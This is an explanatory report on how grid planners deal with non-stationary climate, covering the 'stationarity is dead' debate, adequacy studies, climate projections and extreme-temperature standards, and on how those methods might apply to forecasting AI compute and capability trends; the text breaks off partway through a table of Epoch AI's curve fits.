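# Planning when the past no longer predicts: climate uncertainty methods from grid planning and their use for AI forecasts

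## Stationarity and the argument for borrowing from grid planning

Electricity planners decide years ahead how many power stations, lines and transformers a region will need, and they have long relied on weather records. Air conditioning on hot afternoons drives peak demand, and a few decades of measured temperatures used to give a fair idea of how hot those afternoons would get. A warming climate has made the records a less reliable guide, so planners now add climate projections and scenarios to them. Some also choose plans that do tolerably well in many different futures, or plans with built-in points for changing course. AI forecasters have a problem that looks similar. They project past trends forward, such as steady growth in the computing power used for training, and those trends may not last either. Whether the planners' methods would help them depends on what each method requires.

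The old method needed stationarity: the property of a process whose statistics (its mean, its spread, the frequency of its extremes) do not change over time. The mathematicians Kolmogorov and Khinchin gave the idea its exact form in the 1930s. In the version that Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, use, a random process X(t) is stationary if and only if

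F(x(t₁), x(t₂), …, x(tₙ)) = F(x(t₁+τ), x(t₂+τ), …, x(tₙ+τ))

for every n, every choice of times t₁ to tₙ and every shift τ, where F is the joint probability distribution. Slide the whole set of dates forward by ten years and the odds come out the same. The values themselves may swing as widely as they like. A river that floods one year and nearly dries up the next can be perfectly stationary.

### What fixed odds give a planner

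Suppose that the hottest temperature of each year in some city follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C. (Engineers usually fit a skewed distribution to annual maxima, but a normal one makes the arithmetic simpler.) Each year then has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding about 39.9°C, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Planners call this temperature the 1-in-10-year peak and say that its return period is ten years. The term means both that the chance is one in ten this year and that such a year comes about once a decade, and these two meanings agree only because the odds are the same every year.

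If the mean rises by 1°C and the spread stays the same, the old 1-in-10 level is only 0.61 standard deviations above the new mean, and the chance of passing it is 27 per cent, or about one year in four. The frequency of rarer events rises by a larger factor. The old 1-in-100 level, 41.5°C, becomes roughly a 1-in-21 event, nearly five times as frequent. This is a problem for planners, who care most about the tail of the distribution and know least about it. Hirsch (2011), in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management*, calls it a paradox that the available methods give better insight into changes in average conditions than into changes in extremes.

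Grid planning has rules of this kind. According to *Electricity demand planning forecasts should consider climate non-stationarity to maintain reserve margins* (2017), utilities in the United States typically build enough generation for the 90th-percentile hottest peak, plus a reserve of at least 15 per cent, but this rule is fully effective only in a stationary climate. In *Weathering Adaptation*, Brockway and Dunn (2019) found that planners in California based their 1-in-10 weather year on a statistical analysis of historical data, although the equipment they were buying would stay in service for decades.

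When the odds change from year to year, a return period no longer has one meaning. Serinaldi (2015), in *Dismissing return periods!*, argues that attempts to extend the concept to changing conditions lead to further misconceptions, and prefers the risk of failure over the whole design life. If pₜ is the chance of failure in year t and the years are independent, that risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a transformer that fails above 41.5°C and has to last thirty years, the risk is 26 per cent if the odds stay at 1 in 100 a year. If the mean rises steadily by 1°C over those thirty years, the risk is a little over half.

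If the odds are fixed, old data are also as useful as recent data. With forty independent annual peaks from the city above, the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.24°C, and another forty years of records would cut that to 0.17°C. If the mean is drifting, the extra decades still reduce the noise, but they bias the estimate towards the past climate.

### The dispute over whether stationarity is dead

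In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in the journal *Science* that stationarity was dead. *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) restates their argument, which is based more on physics than on river records. Warming changes how much water the air can hold, how much snow accumulates and where rain falls, so the distribution of a quantity like annual streamflow must change too. Hydrologists had dealt with changing distributions before. Downstream of a growing city, for example, they could use experience from other catchments to estimate how paving affects runoff, and check the method against the past. They have no such check for climate change, because there is no other Earth to learn from.

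Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, counted 1,350 papers containing the slogan by March 2014, and thought that most of them misused the word "stationarity". They and the other critics argued that a model with changing statistics is useful only if somebody can predict how those statistics will change. They did not deny that the environment changes.

*Stationarity* (Lins and Cohn, 2011) makes the mildest version of the case, that a simple model with familiar flaws may be better than a sophisticated one of doubtful relation to reality when nobody understands the long-term behaviour of a process. The evidence is in an earlier version of the paper, published in *Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management* (Olsen, Kiang and Waskom, 2010). Lins and Cohn applied six trend tests to the average temperature of the Northern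 Hemisphere from 1856 to 2004. All six gave a similar slope, between 0.45 and 0.53°C per century, but very different probabilities of so strong a trend if nothing had changed. A test that treats the years as independent put the probability at about 2 in 10²⁷. Allowing for short-term memory, in which one warm year makes the next more likely to be warm, raised it to 5 in 10¹¹. Also allowing for long-term persistence, meaning slow excursions that can last for decades or centuries in a stationary process, raised it to 7 per cent, which most statisticians would not call significant.

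That result is a good reason to distrust a trend when the only evidence for it is a single series. It is no reason to doubt that the hemisphere is warming, because the case for warming never rested on one temperature series. Lins and Cohn's other example shows the same problem more simply. Alaska warmed between 1951 and 2001, but nearly everywhere in the state the temperature drifted slightly down until 1976, jumped by about 3°C, and drifted slightly down again. An analyst would therefore find warming over a period that includes the jump, but cooling over a period entirely before or after it.

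Montanari and Koutsoyiannis define non-stationarity more strictly. The model's statistics must be a deterministic function of time, which the modeller has derived from logic, mathematics or physics and then verified against data. By this definition, if the mean will move but nobody knows which way, the movement counts as added randomness, and the modeller should use a stationary model with a wider spread. In the city above, a planner who allows the mean to shift by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 1°C around zero, gets a total standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8°C. The 1-in-10 level rises from 39.9 to 40.3°C, although nobody has predicted a trend.

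They also treat the choice as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A model with a trend has more parameters to estimate, so its estimates vary more, but they are less biased if the trend is real. With forty years of independent peaks, assuming a constant mean gives a standard error of 0.24°C, while fitting a straight line and extending it twenty years past the end of the record gives one of 0.85°C. Counting both bias and variance, the line gives the better estimate only if the true trend is steeper than about 0.2°C per decade and continues unchanged. If the assumed trend is wrong, the estimate can have more bias as well as more variance.

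In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) reworked three published flood analyses, for Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, and added confidence intervals. Where analysts had inferred the form of the change from the data alone, the choice of form added uncertainty, and the non-stationary models offered no practical gain in accuracy. Serinaldi and Kilsby advise keeping a stationary model that allows for persistence in such cases.

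In reply, Milly and colleagues agreed that any hydrological model needs a stationary random part. They wrote the flow that reaches the dam as Z = a + bz, where z is stationary noise and a and b change with time in a way that physics may explain. Their claim that stationarity is dead was about Z. They agreed that extra parameters increase variance, but asked whether planners should leave out the uncertainty that climate change brings merely because it is hard to quantify. They pointed to the opposite mistake of missing a real trend because noise still hides it. They also pointed out an inconsistency in the critics' position. Widening the spread for the future, as the critics recommend, lets the distribution change between the record and the plan, which is non-stationarity.

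Milly and colleagues are more convincing about whether to act, but their critics are more convincing about what counts as grounds for acting. Taken literally, the demand for a deterministic law would rule out even the urban-runoff models that both sides accept, and Milly and colleagues note that reliability is a matter of degree. Yet both sides want a reason from outside the series, beyond a bend in the curve, to believe that a change will continue. In 2015 Milly and colleagues still did not think that anyone had found a proper successor to the stationary methods. In *Note on the Assumption of Hydrologic Stationarity*, Matalas suggests that planners meanwhile ask how much economic regret to expect from keeping the assumption. Regret here means how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that arrives. It may be small even if the assumption is wrong, provided the system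 has slack.

### Projections and forecasts

Part of the quarrel was over what climate models produce. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis complained that many hydrologists took their output for credible predictions of the distant future. Milly and colleagues disowned that reading. They understand a model run as a sample of possible futures, subject to error and conditional on an assumed path for the composition of the atmosphere. That is a projection, a statement of what would follow under stated assumptions. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, and to get one from projections somebody has to say how likely the assumptions are:

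P(outcome) = Σ P(outcome | assumptions) × P(assumptions)

Even when nobody can fill in the last term, a planner can use a projection from the outer edge of the range to test what would fail.

AI forecasting confuses projections with forecasts more often than climate work does. "If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, models will reach a given score in three years" is a projection. Without the first clause, it becomes a forecast that implicitly assigns a probability of one to that growth rate. A trend line on a chart makes this mistake easy because it doesn't show the condition it depends on.

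### What AI forecasters held constant

AI capability never had a constant level, so the planner's picture of fixed odds around a fixed mean does not fit it. Forecasters instead treated its rate of change as constant. In Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's comparison from mechanics, a body with no force acting on it changes position but keeps its velocity, while under a constant force its velocity changes but its acceleration stays the same. Science often advances by finding the quantity that stays constant. Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, similarly notes that taking the differences between successive values of a trending series can reveal a stationary one.

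The time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, after t months it is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d). The horizon grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each month, apart from some noise. The monthly increases in the logarithm may well be stationary, and a forecaster who extends its trend line assumes they are.

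The other thing that might stay constant is the relation between inputs and results. A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, training data and computing power. It can still hold when growth in computing power slows. A forecaster who knows the new path of spending can then recalculate, much as a hydrologist does for a catchment with more paving. If the formula itself stops fitting, the forecaster can no longer use it to calculate results from the inputs. Both events are structural breaks, points in time at which a trend or relation that fitted earlier data stops fitting, but they require different corrections to the forecast.

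Mistakes about a growth rate also do more harm to a forecast than mistakes about a level, because the resulting error grows over time. A planner who misjudges the mean peak temperature by 1°C will still be off by 1°C in thirty years, if nothing else changes. But suppose an AI time horizon of one hour has been doubling every six months and starts doubling every four months. After two years, the old trend gives 16 hours and the new one gives 64. After three years, they give 64 and 512 hours.

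The AI forecaster also has less data to estimate from. Forty summers are roughly forty draws from one distribution, while a few years of AI progress are a single path with a handful of annual growth rates. The Alaskan difficulty is also worse here. One large jump, from a new training method for instance, leaves the growth rate the same before and after it, but a line fitted across the jump will be steeper than the trend on either side.

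### The argument for transfer

Grid planners and AI forecasters mostly work from separate literatures, so the comparison between them is largely assembled here. The nearest thing to a bridge is a set of training slides for electricity regulators. In it Lempert (2021), in *Planning in a Non-Stationary Climate*, gives examples of deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision do not know or do not agree on how likely the possible futures are. Two of the three examples are future technology capabilities and today's return period for extreme events. Lempert does not develop the parallel, and a shared label is thin support for shared methods. Spelled out, the argument for borrowing has five premises:

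1. The regularities behind AI forecasts have changed or can change.
2. Something better than the record exists to project from.
3. The spread of models shows how uncertain a projection is.
4. Good choices are possible without agreed probabilities.
5. Plans can be revised in time.

If the first is false, a fitted trend line is enough and there is no need to borrow methods from grid planning. There is evidence of shifts in several AI trends, but after Lins and Cohn, a change of slope in a short series is not enough to establish one. The hydrologists' dispute matters most for the second. Milly and colleagues could appeal to thermodynamics when the river records showed no clear trend, but AI forecasters have no obvious equivalent. The third follows climate science in running many models and treating the range of results as a measure of uncertainty, which works only if the models do not all share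 the same mistake.

The last two premises are about decisions, and they can hold even if the second and third fail. A utility that doesn't know how hot 2050 will be can still see that one plan copes with most of the possible range while a cheaper one does not. It can also postpone part of the decision if it notices the change early enough to build what it then needs. For a grid, that means comparing how many years of warning it will have with how many years construction takes. An AI forecaster whose trend has moved from a six-month to a four-month doubling has much less time to notice the change.

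## How grid planners put climate projections in place of weather records

Climate models give grid planners a better basis for projections than the weather record does. But getting from a climate model to a decision about power stations takes many steps, and most planners have completed only some of them.

### From weather years to a loss-of-load expectation

Grid planners use weather data in resource adequacy studies, which test whether a power system has enough supply to meet demand at an accepted level of risk. *Incorporating climate change effects into the European power system adequacy assessment* (Harang, Heymann and Stoop, 2020) describes the study that ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published in 2019 for the year 2025. The planners used the weather of 35 past years, 1982 to 2016. For every hour of those years, they calculated what demand would be if the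 same temperatures came back in 2025, with the heat pumps and electric cars expected by then, and how much power wind farms, solar panels and rivers would supply. Power stations also break down without warning, so the planners combined each weather year with 20 random patterns of breakdowns, which gave 700 simulated versions of 2025. They ran these through a market model, which simulates power moving between countries where the lines allow it, and counted the hours in which generation and imports together could not meet demand.

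The average count is the loss-of-load expectation, or LOLE:

LOLE = (LLD₁ + LLD₂ + … + LLDₙ) / N

Here LLDⱼ is the number of hours of shortfall in run j, and N is the number of runs. An hour with a 10-megawatt shortfall counts the same as one with a 5-gigawatt shortfall, so planners also calculate the expected energy not served, which is the average amount of energy that customers wanted but did not get.

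Suppose the 700 runs contain 2,100 hours of shortfall in total. The LOLE is then 3 hours a year, but this average may not describe any actual year. If all the shortfalls come from three very cold winters, the system has no shortfall in 32 of the 35 weather years and an average of 35 hours in each of the other three. The LOLE then depends on how often such winters come. If they became half as frequent, it would fall to 1.5 hours even if no new power stations were built.

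Planners take both the hour-by-hour weather and its odds from the record, counting each of the 35 years equally. In a warming climate, this gives too much weight to cold winters, which have become rarer, and too little to hot summers, which have become more common. The record may also lack the hottest hours that the new climate can produce. Changes in how weather events combine are harder to spot. Dubus, Troccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems*, give the example of a heatwave that coincides with a drought, which affects demand and hydropower at once.

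Heat reduces supply in other ways too. Smith notes in *READi Insights*, a guidance note from the American power industry's research institute EPRI, that rising temperatures lower the safe capacity of power lines while raising the average load on them. Power stations need cool water, and research that Harang and colleagues review suggests that if Europe's rivers were 1 to 2°C warmer in summer, its power stations would lose 10 to 19 per cent of their usable capacity in that season.

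### Giving recent years more weight

The smallest change is to keep the record but give later years more weight. Take the city from the previous section, with forty annual peak temperatures and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and let each year count half as much as the year a decade after it. The average age of the data falls from about 20 years to 11. If the city has been warming by 0.3°C per decade, the estimated mean is now about 0.3°C behind the present climate, compared with 0.6°C before. But the estimate is noisier. The forty weighted years contain as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, so the standard error rises from 0.24 to 0.30°C. If warming continues at the same rate, the estimate is still more than 0.9°C too low for equipment that has to cope with the climate twenty years from now.

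This method assumes only that the near future will resemble the recent past more than the distant past. It needs no theory of why the climate is changing, so an AI forecaster could use it as easily as a grid planner. Its weakness is that a few recent years may be unusual by chance. In *Reasonable worst-case stress-test scenarios for the UK energy sector*, a report for the UK's Climate Change Committee, Bloomfield examined 83 years of weather and found that several decades each had a handful of years bad enough for the British grid to rank as 1-in-10 events. Chance alone would put about one in each decade. The hydrologists in the stationarity dispute warned about this kind of persistence, and a planner who gave most weight to a mild decade would miss it.

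The extreme version of the same method is to drop the older years, which changes the weather planners prepare for. Bloomfield's 1-in-50 year for the worst hours on today's British grid is 1945 if the record starts in 1940, but 1995 if planners use only the latest forty years.

### Warming the old years

A planner with an outside estimate of the warming can add it to past temperatures. ENTSO-E did something similar with its weather database. Up to version 3.0, the database held only a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Dubus and colleagues write that in version 3.1 the developers corrected the temperatures for the warming trend but did not directly represent any future climate.

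To work out how the extra degree changes demand, Harang and colleagues fitted a curve relating demand to temperature in each market zone and used it to adjust every hour's demand. They had considered multiplying all demand by a single factor, but that would treat a milder winter day and a hotter summer day alike. Suppose a country's demand in gigawatts is 50 + 0.05(T − 16)², where T is the temperature in °C. Warming a winter hour from −5 to −4°C cuts demand from 72 to 70 GW, while warming a summer hour from 30 to 31°C raises it from 59.8 to 61.3 GW.

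For rivers, they changed the seasonal pattern of the flow and then the yearly total, using rough data. They read the seasonal patterns off published charts for 11 river stations and applied the nearest station's pattern to each zone. They took the change in the yearly total from another study, which used a different emission scenario and period.

With only demand adjusted, the average LOLE across Europe fell by 59 per cent and unserved energy by 30 per cent, because most of Europe runs short in winter and warmer winters need less heating. The highest demand peak fell in 39 of the 53 zones, and the shortfalls disappeared in Germany, Poland, Finland and several others. With the rivers adjusted as well, LOLE was 56 per cent lower than without climate change, but unserved energy was only 11 per cent lower. Adding the rivers therefore raised LOLE by 7 per cent and unserved energy by 27 per cent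 compared with adjusting demand alone. These figures imply that the remaining shortfalls are about twice as deep, on average, as those in the original study. They are also in different places. In Turkey, LOLE rose by 60 per cent with demand adjusted and by 110 per cent with the rivers added, and in Cyprus it more than doubled in both cases.

Harang and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the effect of climate change by 2025, because they assumed strong warming and used data for later decades. For most of Europe, where warming helps, this makes the study less cautious, although an upper bound would usually make it more so. A planner who accepted the 56 per cent would build too little.

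Shifting the old years assumes that the new climate is the old one plus a constant. Cold spells and heatwaves keep their length, their order and their spread around the mean, and the wind does not change at all. The demand curve also stays the same, although people may buy air conditioners as summers get hotter. Harang and colleagues also did not model whether low rivers coincide with peak demand, which may matter a great deal. They cite Turner and colleagues' study of the American Pacific Northwest, in which warming removed the tight periods in winter but doubled the number of summer shortfalls. Half of the added risk came from high demand coinciding with low hydropower.

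### Series from climate models

Planners need simulated weather from a climate model to represent changes in the whole pattern of weather. Smith says the main practical obstacle is that global climate models generally produce daily data, while planners need hourly data because demand and renewable output change quickly within a day. The cells of a global model are also far too large to show the wind at a particular site.

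Downscaling turns this coarse output into local, often hourly, data. In statistical downscaling, analysts fit a relation between the model's coarse values and detailed local data from the past, then apply it to the model's projections. In dynamical downscaling, they run a finer regional weather model using the global model's output as the conditions at its edges, which takes far more computing time. They then correct for bias. For example, if the model's simulated past is 2°C too cool on the hottest days, they may add 2°C to the hottest days of its simulated future. Lastly, they convert the weather into power. Because the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, a wind speed that is 10 per cent too low gives about 27 per cent too little power over much of a turbine's range.

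These methods still assume stationarity, though now in the model's errors, because a correction fitted to the past has to remain right in a warmer climate. Those errors can be large. Slides from ESIG (2026), an American association of grid specialists, list known biases that include near-surface winds that are too weak over the western United States and sunlight that is 21 per cent too strong at humid eastern sites.

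The level of detail planners need from climate simulations depends on the question. In *Impact of Climate Simulation Resolutions on Future Energy System Reliability Assessment*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared coarse and fine simulations for the Texas grid between 2033 and 2043. The coarse simulations gave a rough estimate of reliability, while the fine ones gave more detail about the extreme events in which supply was scarcest. Using both, they concluded that Texas should prepare for severe winter blackouts caused by extreme cold.

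Europe now has a common set of such data, the Pan-European Climate Database 4.2. ENTSO-E developed it with the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service, after the European Commission and the EU's energy regulators' agency asked ENTSO-E to include climate change in its studies. According to Dubus and colleagues, the database contains the historical reanalysis plus projections to 2100 from six global climate models, each under four emission pathways. It gives hourly temperature, wind and sunlight on a grid of about 25 km, and it also estimates the output of several types of wind turbine and solar panel.

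The developers calculated wind and solar output with physical models. A statistical model trained on past output would have tied the results to past technology and climate. For hydropower they still use a simple machine-learning model whose only inputs are temperature and precipitation, and Dubus and colleagues want to replace it. The database does not yet include demand, so users have to calculate it from the temperatures.

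The projections cover 85 years for each combination of climate model and pathway, or 2,040 simulated years in total, which is more than any adequacy model can use. *Bridging the climate to energy data gap* (van Duinen, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for a detailed power-system model at between one and thirty years, because the model has to work out hour by hour which power stations run and what the network can carry. Planners therefore have to choose which years to use, and they have often done so by convention, for example by taking those around the target date.

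To measure how good such a choice is, van Duinen and colleagues took 180 years from the database, with thirty years (2016 to 2045) from each of six models under one middling pathway. For each candidate subset, they calculated how much "work" it would take to turn its distribution of daily demand, wind, solar and hydropower into that of the full set. They did this separately for summer and winter so that a windy summer could not make up for a calm winter. There are about 10³⁴ ways to pick 30 years out of 180, so they used a search algorithm that keeps swapping years and sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck. Their best 30 years for Europe matched the full set as well as a typical random draw of 130. The 36 years in ENTSO-E's 2025 adequacy assessment scored almost 2.5 times worse for Europe, and more than 3.5 times worse for the Netherlands alone.

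The score measures how well a subset matches the weather. A better score does not guarantee a more accurate LOLE, because LOLE may depend on two or three extreme weeks. Van Duinen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to chosen extremes in studies that need them. They also assume that the climate has no relevant trend between 2016 and 2045, so a planner who follows them would replace the old stationary climate with another stationary climate, centred on 2030. The resulting error is probably small for a target date near 2030, but not for a power line that will stand for eighty years.

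France's grid operator RTE started earlier, with less varied data. For its 2025 network plan, it used three sets of 200 simulated years from the national weather service, one for today's climate and two for the 2050s under different emission pathways. Two hundred years cover rare weather much better than 35, but all came from a single climate model. Dubus and colleagues count this as a limitation, because climate models disagree and more runs of the same model do not reveal its errors.

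### Higher risk in some systems, lower in others

*Climate change reshapes resource adequacy risks and optimal renewable energy siting* (Qiu, Khorramfar and colleagues, 2026) may be the most detailed study so far. The researchers combined climate projections on a 12-km grid with models that choose, county by county, where to build in New England and Texas. Both systems were low-carbon and relied on wind and sun. When the researchers tested systems designed for the historical climate under the projected mid-century climate, shortfalls became up to five times as frequent. The main cause was consecutive days of low renewable output, made worse by rising demand for cooling and by where the model had put the solar farms and power lines.

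Avoiding most of this cost little. In Texas, moving wind capacity westward kept the system adequate at almost no extra cost, because the state needed more wind farms anyway. New England needed 2.34 per cent more investment, mainly in solar power and in transmission near the cities.

A fivefold rise is less alarming if shortfalls were very rare to begin with. A system optimised by computer for one climate also has little slack for another, so real grids, which have old plants and reserve margins, may be less affected. The low cost of adaptation is probably the more useful result, but it too depends on the climate projections being right about where the wind will blow.

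In *Climate change impacts on net load under technological uncertainty*, Bloin-Wibe, Fischer and colleagues (2025) used simulated weather for 1995–2015 and 2080–2100 to calculate net load, which is demand minus renewable generation, for eight designs of Europe's grid. They counted an hour as high if its net load was in the top tenth for that design across both periods. In a net-zero system with fully electric heating, warming halved the number of high hours, because they came mostly in winter and spring. In a wind-heavy system with today's share of electric heating, warming raised the number by 30 per cent, mostly in summer and autumn. The choice of design changed net load more than the climate did. The researchers left out batteries and fuel-burning power stations, so a high hour is a sign of stress, not a blackout.

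These results fit those of Harang and colleagues. Warming lowers the risk of power shortages where heating demand causes them, and raises it where the cause is cooling demand, low rivers or still air. A planner can't tell whether it is safe to rely on past weather until someone has worked out when the future system will be short of power.

### Stress tests built on chosen events

Some planners test whether the system would survive a particular bad week or year instead of simulating the full range of weather. Bloomfield designed tests of this kind for Britain. She fed the weather of 1940 to 2022 into models of the British power system as it was in 2021 and as it might be in 2035 and 2050, and calculated demand minus wind and solar output for every hour. The highest hourly figure in each year shows how much other capacity the system needs, and the yearly total shows how much energy must come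 from storage, imports or other power stations. For each measure, she picked the actual years closest to a 1-in-10, 1-in-20 and 1-in-50 event.

The two measures often pick out different years. The worst single hour for today's system came in a cold, still spell on 27 December 1995, but 2010 is a better test of a whole year. The average worst hour rises from 42 GW today to 78 GW in 2035 and 106 GW in 2050, mostly because heating and transport switch to electricity. But the yearly total falls, and by 2050 wind and solar output exceeds demand over the year.

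Bloomfield then checked the old weather against UKCP18, the national climate projections. The detailed version, on a 2.2-km grid, has 12 runs that all follow one high-emission pathway, but she wanted to study a more moderate future. So from each run she took the twenty years when the world was 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation to represent the 2030s, and the twenty when it was 2°C warmer to represent 2050. This gave 240 simulated years for each warming level. The method assumes that British weather depends on how warm the world is and hardly at all on how fast it warmed.

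In these runs, warming lowered the peak by about 3.5 GW in the 2035 system and 4 GW in the 2050 system, or roughly 5 per cent, because milder winters reduce heating demand more than weaker winds reduce supply. She concluded that tests based on past weather are valid but conservative. The location of wind farms made a bigger difference, and modelling 2050 with the farms in their current locations overstated the peak by 6 GW on average.

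Her conclusion holds for a system whose shortages come in winter. She did not model growth in air conditioning, and the projections may miss unlikely but severe climate changes. All 12 runs also came from one family of climate models.

The United States now requires grid planners to test their systems against extreme temperatures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that existing standards did not make planners study extreme heat and cold, even though both had repeatedly forced operators to cut off customers' power. In Order 896 (Federal Register, 2023), FERC told the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory standards, to add this requirement. NERC could base its test cases on past extremes "and/or future meteorological projections".

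NERC's standard TPL-008-1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, relies on past weather. Planners must test the transmission network against one heat event and one cold event at least every five years. They must write a corrective plan if the network fails with all its equipment working, or after losing a single line, transformer or generator. Each event must come from at least forty years of temperature data and rank among the twenty most extreme by its three-day average. This rule is lenient, since a region may have an event as extreme as the twentieth-ranked one about every other year.

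NERC built its own library of events entirely from past weather, although the dataset it used for the United States also has projected hourly weather up to 2099. According to its *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024), staff searched the years 1980 to 2022 for events that ranked near the top in one region or in several at once, and gave recent events no priority. The recommended heat events are from 2006, 2012 and 2021, and the cold events all fall between December 1989 and January 1994. Six events are too few to establish a trend, but if warming continues, the cold tests will probably be harsher than necessary and the heat tests too mild.

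NERC's *TPL-008-1 Benchmark Temperature Events* (2025) allows planners who disagree with a benchmark event to agree on another for their zone. They must also adjust demand and generation to the conditions of the planning year. An American planner who follows the standard therefore tests a future grid against past weather, much as Bloomfield did, but without her check against climate projections.

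### How much ordinary practice still relies on history

FERC has held that planners cannot simply project historical weather patterns forward, according to *FERC Homes in on Transmission*, a summary by the consultancy ScottMadden. Yet when FERC approved TPL-008-1 in February 2025, it accepted events drawn from 43 years of history and wrote that it expected NERC to keep working to extend the library to projections. NERC plans to update the events in the third year of a five-year cycle that began in December 2024, using newer temperature data and any other factors it considers relevant by then.

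Europe is only slightly further along. Dubus and colleagues report that only a few grid operators, among them RTE and Belgium's Elia, had adopted climate projections before the new database, and that operators' approaches still differ. ENTSO-E plans to use the database in its 2026 adequacy assessment and ten-year network plan. Smith describes relying on historical weather as the traditional approach in the wider industry, and one that is still common. MIT's *For energy systems that power a reliable grid* (2026), an article about the work of Qiu and colleagues, says that developers and grid operators rarely consider climate change when they decide where to build.

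New climate science takes a long time to reach a grid plan, partly because climate scientists have to run the models, a climate service has to process the output, and planners have to fit it into software that can handle thirty years at most. Michael Howland, the senior researcher on the New England and Texas study, says its fine-scale models take too much computing for grid operators to use in their daily work, and he hopes to develop faster ones.

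## AI capability and compute trends and the evidence that they have changed

Grid planners had a physical reason to expect hotter summers, whatever their temperature records showed. AI forecasters rely much more on records of past progress, so it matters whether the trends in those records have changed. They have changed for programming and mathematics, where progress is faster than it was a few years ago, but nobody knows precisely how much faster.

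### Compute, time horizons and the ECI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so outsiders may have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the training compute of frontier models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, a four- to fivefold increase each year.

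Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold.

METR's time horizon measures what the models can do. To create it, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of tasks and had AI models try the same ones. By March 2026, when METR published an analysis of the method, the set had about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which would take a human anything from a second to 30 hours. A model usually tries each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

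p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. For a model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives a 30 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour task. The chance reaches 80 per cent only for tasks of 1.2 hours or less, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may still be unreliable on a two-hour task.

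*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the main points on the chart. The horizon was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a human about a working week.

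The doubling time has fallen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure in Faisal's article is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

The third series, the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI links the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the chance that a model with ability θ gets question j right is σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)), where bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can then have comparable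 scores even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks, as long as other models were evaluated on both.

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. But in October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A model's score can change even if the model doesn't, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. Epoch AI has also changed its estimation method to get better estimates of uncertainty, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The newest leaders are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

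### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most systematic test of whether progress has sped up. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fits eight curves to each measure, where y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

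| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
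| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
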